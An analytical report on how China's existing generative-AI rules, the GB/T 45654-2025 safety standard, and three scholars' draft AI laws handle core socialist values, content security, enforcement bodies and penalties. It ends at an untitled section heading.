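# Values and content-security provisions in China's draft Artificial Intelligence Law proposals

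## Who sets the content rules for AI in China, and what they require now

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. A company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must follow a set of narrower rules, and the country's internet regulator takes the lead on most of them. These rules cover the political content of the system's output as well as more familiar matters such as privacy and copyright. Groups of scholars have published drafts of a general AI law since August 2023, and the government has included such a law in some of its yearly plans and left it out of others. The effect of any of these drafts would depend on what the existing rules require.

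Chinese rules use "core socialist values" as a standard for content. These are the twelve values on the Communist Party's official list: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The practical duty that accompanies this standard is content security, which means keeping a service from producing or spreading information that Chinese law bans, including political content.

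### The Propaganda Department and the internet regulator

The Central Propaganda Department, officially called the Publicity Department in English, is the Communist Party organ that directs ideology, media and publishing. Li Shulei, a member of the Party's Political Bureau, heads the department, according to Xinhua's *Symposium held to study Xi's works on culture* (2026). Although it is not a government ministry, the department has held the state's powers over the press, publishing and film since a reorganisation in 2018. It exercises them under government names such as the National Press and Publication Administration.

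The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads regulation of online content and generative AI services. The same office, with the same staff, website and director, also has a Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The Party journal *Qiushi* listed all three titles with an article by Zhuang in its 23rd issue of 2026. The CAC republished the article on 1 December.

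So the official in charge of AI content rules holds three posts, and in one of them is Li Shulei's deputy. The CAC should therefore not be seen as a technical regulator separate from the Party's ideological work, though this does not prove that the Propaganda Department wrote any particular clause. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, Zhuang (庄, 2026) calls the Party's overall leadership of internet work the essential feature of the Chinese approach, and repeats Xi Jinping's warning that a Party unable to master the internet cannot stay in power for long. Zhuang also writes that regulators used to manage mainly information, but now manage data, algorithms, large models and AI agents too. The older work has hardly shrunk. Between 2021 and 2025, the CAC's clean-up campaigns removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts across the internet as a whole.

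### Where the AI rules rank

Three national tiers of Chinese legislation matter here. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank highest. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank second. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, the lowest tier, on their own authority. Almost all AI-specific provisions are on this lowest tier. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou [解, 任 and 周], 2026), a survey by three lawyers, describes the regime as departmental rules and lesser official documents based on three framework laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

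The low rank limits what a departmental rule can do. Where no law or State Council regulation covers a breach, the Administrative Penalty Law lets the rule create only a warning, public criticism or a limited fine. In 2021 the State Council capped such fines at RMB 100,000 (about US$15,000), or RMB 200,000 where the breach endangers life, health or financial security and does actual harm. A departmental rule also cannot create a new government permit, which helps to explain why the CAC uses "filing", in which a company registers its service or algorithm with the regulator. Filing is formally a lighter requirement than a permit, but it is still mandatory for the companies it covers.

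### The Interim Measures, article by article

The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule. According to the promulgating order in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the Measures at its own meeting on 23 May 2023, and six other departments then agreed to them: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The seven departments published the Measures on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August.

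The Central Propaganda Department did not sign the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), but it has a supervisory role under them. Article 16, in the translation carried by the legal database AGORA, gives supervisory duties to departments including "press and publication", and the national press and publication authority is the Propaganda Department under its government name. Article 2 also defers to any separate state rules on using generative AI in news, publishing, film and the arts.

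Under Article 2, the Measures, including their values duty, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train and study a model without these particular duties, and a company can run one for its own staff. The duties apply once the company opens the model to the public through an app or a programming interface. The Measures also cover foreign services. If one breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

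Article 4 holds the political core. Anyone providing or using generative AI must uphold the core socialist values and must not generate content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The article gives the main kinds:

- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the national image
- incitement to separatism, or content that undermines national unity and social stability
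- advocacy of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination
- violence, obscenity and pornography
- false and harmful information

(The translation on AGORA has lost the words "must not generate", which leaves the sentence without its verb. They are there in the Chinese, as a 2024 copy of *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* confirms.)

The ban in that clause draws on prohibitions in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which has carried a similar list since 2016. Repealing the Interim Measures would therefore not make any of this content legal. The duty to "uphold" the values is vaguer. The Measures don't define it or explain how software would fulfill it, and they attach no separate penalty to it. The other paragraphs of Article 4 cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of individuals, and transparency and accuracy.

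Training data has its own article, and politics is largely absent from it. Under Article 7 a provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. The core values do not appear there. (They do appear in the equivalent article of a later rule, as will become clear.)

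Article 9 treats the provider as a producer of online information content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's replies much as a publisher is responsible for its articles. When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the material, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. The retraining requirement is unusual, since an ordinary website can simply delete a post. If a user breaks the law, the provider must warn the user, limit functions or cut off service, and then keep records and report.

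Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures give no threshold for that phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone is an obvious candidate. According to Zhuang, more than 1,300 generative AI services have completed filing, with over five billion registered users between them, a total that must count many people several times. Under Article 19, regulators carrying out an inspection can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

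Under Article 21, the penalty article, regulators apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law or any other law or administrative regulation that covers the breach. If none does, they may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Conduct that meets the legal tests can also lead to police penalties or criminal prosecution. The Measures create no fine of their own, but for a company whose business is the service, suspension is much worse than a fine of RMB 100,000.

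### How a values duty becomes a pass mark

The requirement to "uphold the core socialist values" is too vague for engineers to implement directly, so a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns it into measurable requirements. The state standards bodies issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. One of the individual drafters, the law professor Zhang Linghan, also helped write one of the scholars' draft AI laws.

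The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. But the standard's introduction describes it as support for the filing, testing and evaluation of the services that Article 17 covers, so a company that has to file would be unwise to treat it as optional.

Appendix A sorts the hazards into 31 types. The first eight, grouped as violations of the core socialist values, closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures: subversion, harm to national security and image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false information, and anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. The rest are nine types of discrimination, followed by commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine.

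For a company preparing to file, conforming to core socialist values means avoiding eight kinds of banned content. The test does not check whether an answer promotes any of the twelve values themselves, such as harmony or integrity.

The main text of the standard requires a provider to reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", which here means mainly content in 29 of the 31 types. It also requires at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 types. Appendix B, which is "for reference", describes how to check. The assessor first builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight values risks, and updates it weekly. The assessor then builds question banks and updates them monthly.

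| Test | Minimum bank | Sample | Mark to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions, at least 50 for each values or discrimination risk | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
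| Filtered training data | None | 4,000 items of each data type checked by people, and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

The third row covers questions a model should answer, including ones about China's political system, beliefs, image, history, and heroes and martyrs. This test stops developers from avoiding political trouble in the easiest way, which would be to make the model decline anything touching on politics. The model has to talk about the Chinese system without straying into subversion or harm to the national image. A developer can probably meet both requirements reliably only by training the model towards something near the official account, although the standard does not explicitly require this.

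The test is also looser than it first appears, because the 90 percent mark pools all 31 risks. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, and there is no separate minimum score for the political risks. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Even after a model passes, Article 14 still applies, so any bad answer it gives after launch is illegal content that the provider must remove and report.

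### What regulators have added since

Labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to attach visible or audible labels to AI-generated content and also embed identifying data in the file. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the method. The rules concern where content came from and contain no new political test, but they make a banned image easier to trace to the service that made it.

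An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It brings AI into the top tier of legislation, but it contains no values clause and places no new duty on companies. The same amendment wrote Party leadership of cybersecurity work into the law, which is probably the more significant change for values and content security.

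Ten departments followed in spring 2026 with trial measures on ethics review. (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) dates them to 20 March, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王, 2026), gives 2 April.) Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review that work, and some high-risk work also needs review by outside experts. The measures single out AI that can mobilise public opinion. This is close to the Interim Measures' test for filing, but ethics committees review research and development, whereas the Interim Measures apply only once a product reaches the public.

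The newest rules with an express values clause are the interim measures on AI companions and similar human-like chatbots, which the CAC and four other departments published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. They apply only to services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, not to customer-service bots, work assistants or study tools. Much of the text deals with addiction, minors and the elderly, but its list of banned content, as set out by Latham & Watkins, also goes further than the 2023 list. It adds illegal religious activity, incitement of confrontation between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that deny or belittle its official history. The list also now includes violating the core socialist values, where the 2023 text had only a general duty to uphold them.

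Article 11 of the new measures also requires training data to comply with the core socialist values. The national standard's 5 percent limit had already pushed companies in that direction, but the requirement is now binding for this one class of product. Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

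Unlike the 2023 measures, these include fines for cases that no higher law covers. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach is serious, faces a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000, or up to RMB 200,000 if the breach endangers life and health and causes harm. Both upper limits are the highest that the State Council allows a departmental rule to set.

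## What the draft laws say about values and content

A values clause in a general AI law would rank above the Interim Measures and could cover AI that those measures do not. Three unofficial drafts by scholars give the best available indication of what such a clause might look like.

### The drafting teams

The Model Law comes from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's cyber and information law office, leads the group. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, weeks after the Interim Measures. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published the English translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The group later grew. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024),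 the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

Seven people from seven institutions wrote the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Five teach at universities known for law. Of the other two, one works at Beihang University and one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute. Zhang Linghan, who helped lead the drafting, was on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper.

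The newest text, the Zhejiang draft, comes from the law school and three research institutes at Zhejiang University, which released it on 24 September 2026.

Such drafts have a mixed record. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of comments on the Model Law, gives the example of a personal data protection law that CASS scholars drafted in 2005 at the request of a government office. Little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

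### The Model Law: the same words, applied to everyone

Article 14 is the last article in the Model Law's chapter of general principles. Its first paragraph repeats the core political language of Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word.

| Item | Interim Measures, Article 4 | Model Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Those who provide or use generative AI services | Those who research, develop, provide or use any AI |
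| Upholding core socialist values | Yes | Kept |
| Subversion of state power, overthrow of the socialist system | Banned | Kept |
| Harm to national security, interests or image | Banned | Kept |
| Separatism, harm to national unity and social stability | Banned | Kept |
| Terrorism and extremism | Banned | Kept |
| Ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination | Banned | Kept |
| Violence, obscenity and pornography | Banned | Kept |
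| False and harmful information | Banned | Kept |
| Discrimination in general | Own paragraph | Moved to Article 8, on fairness |
| Intellectual property and fair competition | Own paragraph | Kept |
| Rights of individuals | Own paragraph | Kept, with consumers and workers added |
| Transparency and accuracy | Own paragraph | Transparency moved to Article 6; accuracy not among the general principles |

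The Model Law bans the same kinds of political content as the Interim Measures. In English, the Model Law's closing catch-all covers "other false and harmful information" that the law prohibits, while the Interim Measures' covers anything the law prohibits. This slight difference may only reflect the translation, which DigiChina did not edit for accuracy, and other laws would still ban any prohibited content that the Model Law's catch-all leaves out.

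The bigger change is that more organizations would have to comply. The Interim Measures cover only generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. Under the Model Law, the values duty would also apply to a university laboratory training a model that nobody outside will use, and to a bank running one for its own staff. Article 2, which sets the law's scope, exempts neither.

Article 14 would also cover AI that generates no content, such as a system that looks for cracks in bridges. The ban on generating certain content would not affect such a system, but its developer would still have to "adhere to socialist core values" in building it. Article 14 does not indicate what that would involve, and neither does the national standard's values test, which covers only generated content.

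Article 2 of the Model Law also covers AI work outside China that affects, or may affect, China's national security or public interests, or the lawful rights of people and organisations there. Unlike the Interim Measures, the Model Law would apply to a foreign company even if it offered no service in mainland China. On paper, a foreign laboratory could therefore be bound by the duty on Chinese core values because its model might affect Chinese interests. It is hard to see how anyone would enforce that duty against a company with no business in China.

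In DigiChina's collection, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation that arranged the translation, reads the draft's opening chapter as showing six major concerns: core socialist values, privacy, anti-discrimination, transparency, data security and human control. Zhou gives more attention to the permit system and the provisions on powerful general models than to the values. That emphasis seems fair, because the drafters had to devise a permit system and a new regulator, whereas they could take the values clause from a rule already in force. Its inclusion shows that they saw no reason to leave it out, but it is weaker evidence of the values' importance to the draft than a clause they had written themselves would be.

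### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The team published version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and version 3.0 on 28 June 2025. The published summaries do not make clear whether these versions keep the values clause.

In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues [杨, 张], 2024), a set of short essays by people from both drafting teams, Zhou Hui lists the principles in version 2.0's opening chapter as governance, human autonomy, safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, "and so on". Zhou does not name core socialist values, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The summary published with *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) mentions only "foundational principles".

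According to Zhou Hui, the revision did reduce the burden on smaller and more open projects. Those who only research and develop AI, or whose service stays below a set number of users, would not have to file with the regulator unless their work needs a permit. Those who offer AI free and open-source could have their liability reduced or waived on certain conditions. This partly addressed a complaint by Qiheng Chen, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, that version 1.0 treated open-source models like any others. But the law would still cover these projects even if their liability were waived, so the values clause, if it remains, presumably still applies to them.

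The summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a "safe harbor" for generative AI, a rule that shields a party from liability if certain conditions are met. It is for cases where it is uncertain what caused a harm or who was responsible. This seems to be a rule for disputes over damage, and the summary does not extend it to banned political content.

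### The Scholars' Draft: content duties without the slogan

The ethics article of the Scholars' Draft (Article 3) calls for AI development that is "people-centered", respects personal freedom and dignity, and promotes the people's well-being. The phrase "core socialist values" does not appear there or anywhere else in the English translation. Article 8 requires everyone to obey the law, respect social morality and avoid endangering national security or the public interest.

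The content controls come later, among the duties of particular companies, mainly in Article 47, "Content Security". A provider must take measures to prevent its service from generating "false and harmful information" and other content that laws and regulations prohibit. If it finds illegal content, it must act promptly, for example by stopping the output, removing the material and reporting to the regulator. The article doesn't list subversion, separatism and similar content, but it covers them because other laws already ban them. If the legislature banned more content in other laws, the duty under Article 47 would expand to include it.

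The draft omits the existing duty to retrain a model that has produced illegal content. A regulator might still ask for retraining, because Article 47 gives only examples of what a provider should do.

Article 45, on training data, repeats the Interim Measures' wording on truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. It adds that developers must take "necessary measures" if they find legally prohibited information in the data, but it does not expressly require them to look for it. The draft sets no numerical limit like the national standard's 5 percent.

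Article 46 requires a provider that discovers a user breaking the law to warn the user, restrict functions or cut off service. The provider must also keep the records and report to the regulator. This is close to the existing rule. The article covers all unlawful activity, so it applies equally to generating banned political material and committing fraud.

Article 48 requires AI-generated content to be traceable and to carry hidden identifiers. It also requires visible labels where the public might mistake the content for something else. Nobody may remove or conceal them. The 2025 labelling rules have since made both hidden and visible labels compulsory.

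Article 71 is one of two articles covering settings where political content is especially likely. It requires an organisation that uses AI in an online news service to set up a special system for reviewing and approving items before release, and to ensure that they are accurate. The Interim Measures leave news to separate state rules, so this article would bring news into the general AI law. It sets no political standard for the review, but a Chinese news organisation would already have one.

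Article 73 covers social bots, meaning automated accounts on social media. Their providers must keep the quantity and quality of what the bots publish within reason, and must review the content. The article also forbids users to manipulate public opinion with bots on the quality of goods, business reputation and other evaluations that affect consumers. This ban is aimed at fake reviews, so a political bot campaign would be covered only by the provider's duty to review content or by other laws.

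### "Value alignment", but whose values?

Article 77 is the only provision in the Scholars' Draft that requires developers to address a model's values. Developers of general-purpose AI must ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results to the regulator. In AI research, value alignment means making a system act on the values its designers or users intend, but the article does not specify which values those should be.

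The duty would arguably apply to most of today's large chatbots. It covers what the translation calls "AGI", which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can work in multiple fields. This definition is broader than the term's usual meaning of a machine with human-level abilities.

The phrase looks technical in context, since its stated purpose is safety and trustworthiness and the same article also covers transparency and explainability. If the values come from the draft itself, they are most likely the freedom, dignity and well-being in Article 3. But the developer has to send its assessments to a regulator, which would have to decide what counts as aligned. Unless someone wrote a different test, regulators could use their existing test for core socialist values.

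### Who falls outside the Scholars' Draft

Article 95 excludes personal or family use of AI, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the whole law, including its content duties. The Central Military Commission would make separate rules for military AI. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explains the reasons in the essays by Yang and colleagues.

- Han limits the research exclusion to work that does not result in a product or service. Without it, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet the data quality rules. Development meant for a product stays inside the law.
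- The personal exclusion follows a similar one in the Personal Information Protection Law. Han wants the AI law to deal with relationships in which one side has much more digital power than the other, and would leave household matters to the Civil Code.
- For open-source AI, the argument is practical. Whoever releases a model cannot effectively control what other people build with it, and extra duties would damage an important part of the industry.

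The open-source exclusion matters most for content, since many leading Chinese models are free to download. Releasing one would not trigger Article 47. Turning it into a commercial chatbot presumably would, because Han describes the exclusion as covering the act of providing AI for free as open source. The draft also appears to exempt a free public chatbot whose code is open, but the Interim Measures would still apply to it, since they make no exception for open-source services.

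### Does the silence soften the values duty?

The drafters' explanations partly support the idea that they wanted a softer law. Zhang Linghan writes in the same essays that the draft puts ethics ahead of every other principle so that AI develops in line with the values of human society. Zhang links the draft's people-centred language to the UN's work on AI and to *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Global AI Governance Initiative that China addressed to other governments in October 2023. On this account, the drafters chose language that foreigners could share. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, also find the Scholars' Draft more flexible than the Model Law, which they call centralised and precautionary. (At least four of the five are among the creators of Model Law 3.0, so the criticism does not come from rivals.) But they are comparing how the drafts manage risk, not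 what the drafts let a chatbot write.

The international vocabulary is also less liberal than it may sound. The Initiative calls for people-centred AI and names democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it also requires companies that offer AI abroad to obey local law strictly, and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's social system. It treats people-centred AI as compatible with state control of content, so borrowing its language does not mean rejecting that control.

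The other explanation, which most of the evidence supports, is that the drafters left the matter to existing law. Zheng Zhifeng, another of the seven, argues in the essays that an AI law should be broad and deliberately leave gaps for other legislation to fill. Cheng Ying wants it to fit existing rules because companies complain of overlapping reviews. Yang Jianjun asks for consistency with the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on recommendation algorithms, and lists content security among the duties that the new law should spell out. The wording of Article 47 fits this approach. Still, none of the drafters mentions core socialist values in these essays, and Zheng's main example of a gap is property rights in data, which are unsettled among scholars in a way that the core values are not.

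Chinese legal theory gives another reason not to read the silence as dissent. Qu (瞿, 2024), in *“核心价值观条款”的规范配置及其优化*, separates laws that name the core values from laws that build them in without naming them. Qu thinks explicit clauses have limits and wants better ones, along with more use of the implicit method. The Model Law's Article 14 is an explicit clause that imposes a duty. The Scholars' Draft could be an implicit example, although its drafters do not describe it that way.

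The Scholars' Draft keeps the bans and omits only the general duty to uphold the values. This would change little for a public chatbot, because the Interim Measures impose that duty and would stay in force unless the regulators repealed them. It would matter for AI outside those measures, such as a bank's internal system or a factory robot, whose maker would have the values duty under the Model Law but not under the Scholars' Draft.

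### The Zhejiang draft

Press accounts of the Zhejiang draft do not mention a values clause or a general content clause. The fullest account, *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (Chen [陈], 2026), reports that the team cut the draft from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision. The team also visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with government ministries. The 99 articles could easily include one on values that the press did not mention.

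Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the four sponsoring bodies, argues that danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it. According to the accounts, the draft's main idea is therefore to grade all three. It sets four levels of capability, from assisting a person to acting autonomously, and four levels of "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy and the ability to spot errors. It grades the task's impact as low, general or high. Regulators would look at the combination, so a capable but unreliable system might be acceptable for sorting documents but not for diagnosing a rare disease.

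According to *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (Yi and Shan [易 and 单], 2026), a report in the business publication Caixin, the draft addresses some content questions, all concerning harm to individuals: a provider's responsibility for a language model's errors, training on artists' work without permission, and the position of people who find their faces in AI-made videos.

The Zhejiang draft reportedly presumes that AI tasks are high-impact if they involve life and health, liberty, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education and jobs, social security, or law enforcement and public safety, or if they are likely to affect large numbers of people significantly. Political influence is also missing from this list, whereas the Interim Measures single out services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. A popular chatbot could still count as high-impact because of the number of people it affects.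 The draft also bans some AI applications whatever their impact level, but the press accounts do not list them.

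## Who would enforce the content duties, and with what penalties

The Model Law would create a new national AI regulator, while the Scholars' Draft would leave oversight to the departments that already handle it. The maximum fines are similar but apply to different breaches. The Model Law's values clause is broader, but the penalty for breaching it is weaker, at least in version 1.0.

### The Model Law: a new office, permits and filing

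Article 12 of Model Law 1.0, in the translation on DigiChina, puts a National AI Office in charge of AI "development and management". Local AI authorities would do the same work in the provinces and larger cities, and other departments would cooperate within their own responsibilities. The office would write rules, organise standards, monitor the technology, take complaints and investigate unlawful AI activity.

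The office's strongest tool would be the negative list of AI products and services that need a government permit. The office would lead drafting of the list, weighing a product's economic and social importance against the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. Harm to national security or the public interest counts, so regulators could list large public chatbots for political reasons, though the draft doesn't require it.

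A company would need the permit before it began research on a listed product. The company would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge and working systems for safety, ethics review and emergencies. None of the named conditions concerns content. The office would have ten working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. If a permit holder broke the law and had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, the office could suspend the permit and eventually revoke it.

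Products not on the list would need only filing. The provider would submit its details, the type of algorithm and its own safety assessment within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers were complete, the authority would have 30 working days to issue a filing number. This looks lighter than the present system because the Model Law would let a chatbot start answering questions before its provider files. Wang and colleagues write that generative AI providers must now register with the CAC before they offer a service. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting, makes the same distinction in the essays by Yang and colleagues, describing permits as supervision in advance and filing as supervision afterwards.

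The CAC's existing content test for public chatbots could still apply, because Article 39 requires whatever safety assessments "relevant national regulations" prescribe, presumably including this one.

The draft also gives the office some power over foreign developers whose work affects China. They would have to appoint a representative in the country. If their AI harmed China's national security or public interests, the office could put them on the negative list and restrict or ban their AI in China. These penalties would matter mainly to companies that hope to do business there.

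### The gap behind the values clause

Article 61 sets the Model Law's general penalties. For an ordinary breach, the office warns the company, confiscates illegal gains, and orders the company to correct the breach and to suspend or end the service. A company that refuses to correct the breach faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In a serious case, the limit rises to RMB 50 million or 4 percent of the previous year's turnover, and the company can lose its business licence. The managers responsible can face fines of up to RMB 1 million each.

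The fines in Article 61 of the Model Law apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the values clause is Article 14. The text therefore appears to allow a company to generate banned political content in breach of Article 14 without owing a fine under the Model Law.

The draft's cross-references are unreliable, so this reading needs caution. The chapter on company duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, while Article 51 lists the regulator's own tasks, which a company could hardly breach. The penalty for operating without a permit cites Article 32, which gives the public a right to ask for clarification, but the permit requirement is in Article 24. In the Chinese text, Article 64 has a second paragraph that is missing from the English. It cites Article 42 for cancelling a filing, but that duty is in Article 49. These mismatches look like leftovers from an earlier numbering. Correcting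 them would probably change the range in Article 61 to Articles 33 to 50, which would still leave out Article 14.

A regulator could try to fine a company indirectly, under Articles 38, 46 and 47. Article 38 requires providers to identify and control risks, and Article 46 requires an audit every two years that checks, among other things, whether the system's output is lawful. Article 47 requires internal systems that keep the AI within the law, which would include Article 14 once the Model Law passed. A company with no filter for political content would risk a fine under all three, but one with a good filter that missed a single text would have a reasonable defence, because these articles require systems and checks rather than perfect output.

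If the office found a significant risk or a security incident, it could also summon the company, order changes or an outside audit, and suspend the activity. Article 68 preserves police penalties and criminal prosecution.

All of this concerns version 1.0. According to their summaries, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* and version 3.0, by Zhou and colleagues, both keep the permits, the registry and a set of penalties. The summaries give no penalty amounts and do not indicate whether the drafters closed the gap.

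### The Scholars' Draft: existing departments, and a fine for any breach

The draft by Zhang and colleagues creates no new agency. Under Article 59, the State Council's departments each supervise AI within their own fields, and a coordinating mechanism above them handles strategy and common standards. The CAC would presumably remain in charge of online content. Inspectors could question people, copy records, enter premises and, with their department head's approval, seize equipment.

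The draft has no negative list either. A company would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation required one. The heavier duties fall on "critical AI", which includes foundation models (general models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Once a regulator identified a provider as critical, the provider would have seven working days to register. It would also have to assess its risks every year and report the results. A leading chatbot would probably qualify, though the draft sets no numerical threshold.

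Article 82 penalises any violation of the law, including the content-security duty in Article 47. The lower penalties closely match the Model Law's, but in serious cases the maximum fine is RMB 50 million or 5 percent of turnover. Only a department at provincial level or above can impose this higher fine, and it can also bar the responsible managers from senior posts for a time.

Article 93 would let regulators reduce or waive all of these penalties if a company has an effective system for managing AI risk, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts its punishment. The article makes no exception for political content. In the essays by Yang and colleagues, Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, explains the approach as control during the process combined with leniency afterwards for companies that comply. The Model Law has a similar rule with firmer wording. If a company's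 compliance work passes an evaluation, the breach counts as minor and the company escapes punishment.

Many chatbots run on another company's model, so either company might be held responsible for the output. Article 90 puts liability first on whoever builds, offers or uses the derived product. The foundation model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act, and damage followed. Cheng argues that responsibility should be divided because the company running a service often has little control over the underlying technology.

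The provider of an open-source foundation model would not share this liability. The draft already excludes free and open-source AI altogether, so this exception seems to matter mainly for models that are open-source but not free. The exception covers only the model's provider, not a company that builds a commercial chatbot on the model.

Both drafts also give foundation model developers some enforcement duties. The Scholars' Draft requires developers to sign contracts that limit use and allocate liability. The Model Law goes further and requires developers to take measures such as cutting off customers that seriously violate the law. A developer worried about political content would have good reason to write its own bans into those contracts.

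### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company with a turnover of RMB 2 billion (about US$300 million) last year runs a public chatbot on its own closed model, and the chatbot produces text that incites subversion of state power. The company had weak filters and was slow to remove the text. Its permits and filings are in order, the regulator considers the case serious, and nobody grants leniency or brings a prosecution. The table applies each legal text separately and as written, although the Interim Measures would probably stay in force alongside either draft.

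| | Interim Measures | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The CAC, with other departments in their own fields | The National AI Office or a local AI authority | Probably the CAC, at provincial level or above |
| What the company must do | Stop the output, remove the text, correct the model and report | Follow any correction order; no express duty to remove the text or retrain | Act promptly, for example by stopping the output, removing the text and reporting |
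| Highest fine | None of their own; the amount depends on which higher law covers the breach | None for breaching Article 14 alone; RMB 80 million through a company duty such as risk management | RMB 100 million |
| Can the service be suspended? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two large figures are 4 percent (Model Law) and 5 percent (Scholars' Draft) of a turnover of RMB 2 billion. Both drafts set the limit at RMB 50 million "or" a share of turnover without specifying which applies, so the table uses the larger amount. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above RMB 1.25 billion under the Model Law and RMB 1 billion under the Scholars' Draft. Below those levels the fixed sum is larger, so a start-up with almost no revenue could in theory face the full RMB 50 million.

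The penalty depends heavily on whether the conduct is "serious", a word neither draft defines. If the company corrected the problem when first ordered to, it would forfeit any illegal gains but owe no fine under either draft. If it refused, the maximum fine would be RMB 1 million. If the same conduct were judged serious, the maximum would rise to RMB 80 million or RMB 100 million. Both drafts list factors for setting the penalty, such as the company's past record and the nature of the offence, and a regulator could easily count political sensitivity as part of the latter.

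The example also shows that a law's rank affects how large its fines can be. The 2026 departmental rules on companion chatbots normally cap fines at RMB 100,000 where no higher law applies, a thousandth of the top figure in the Scholars' Draft.

### Would a new office weaken the CAC's hold on content?

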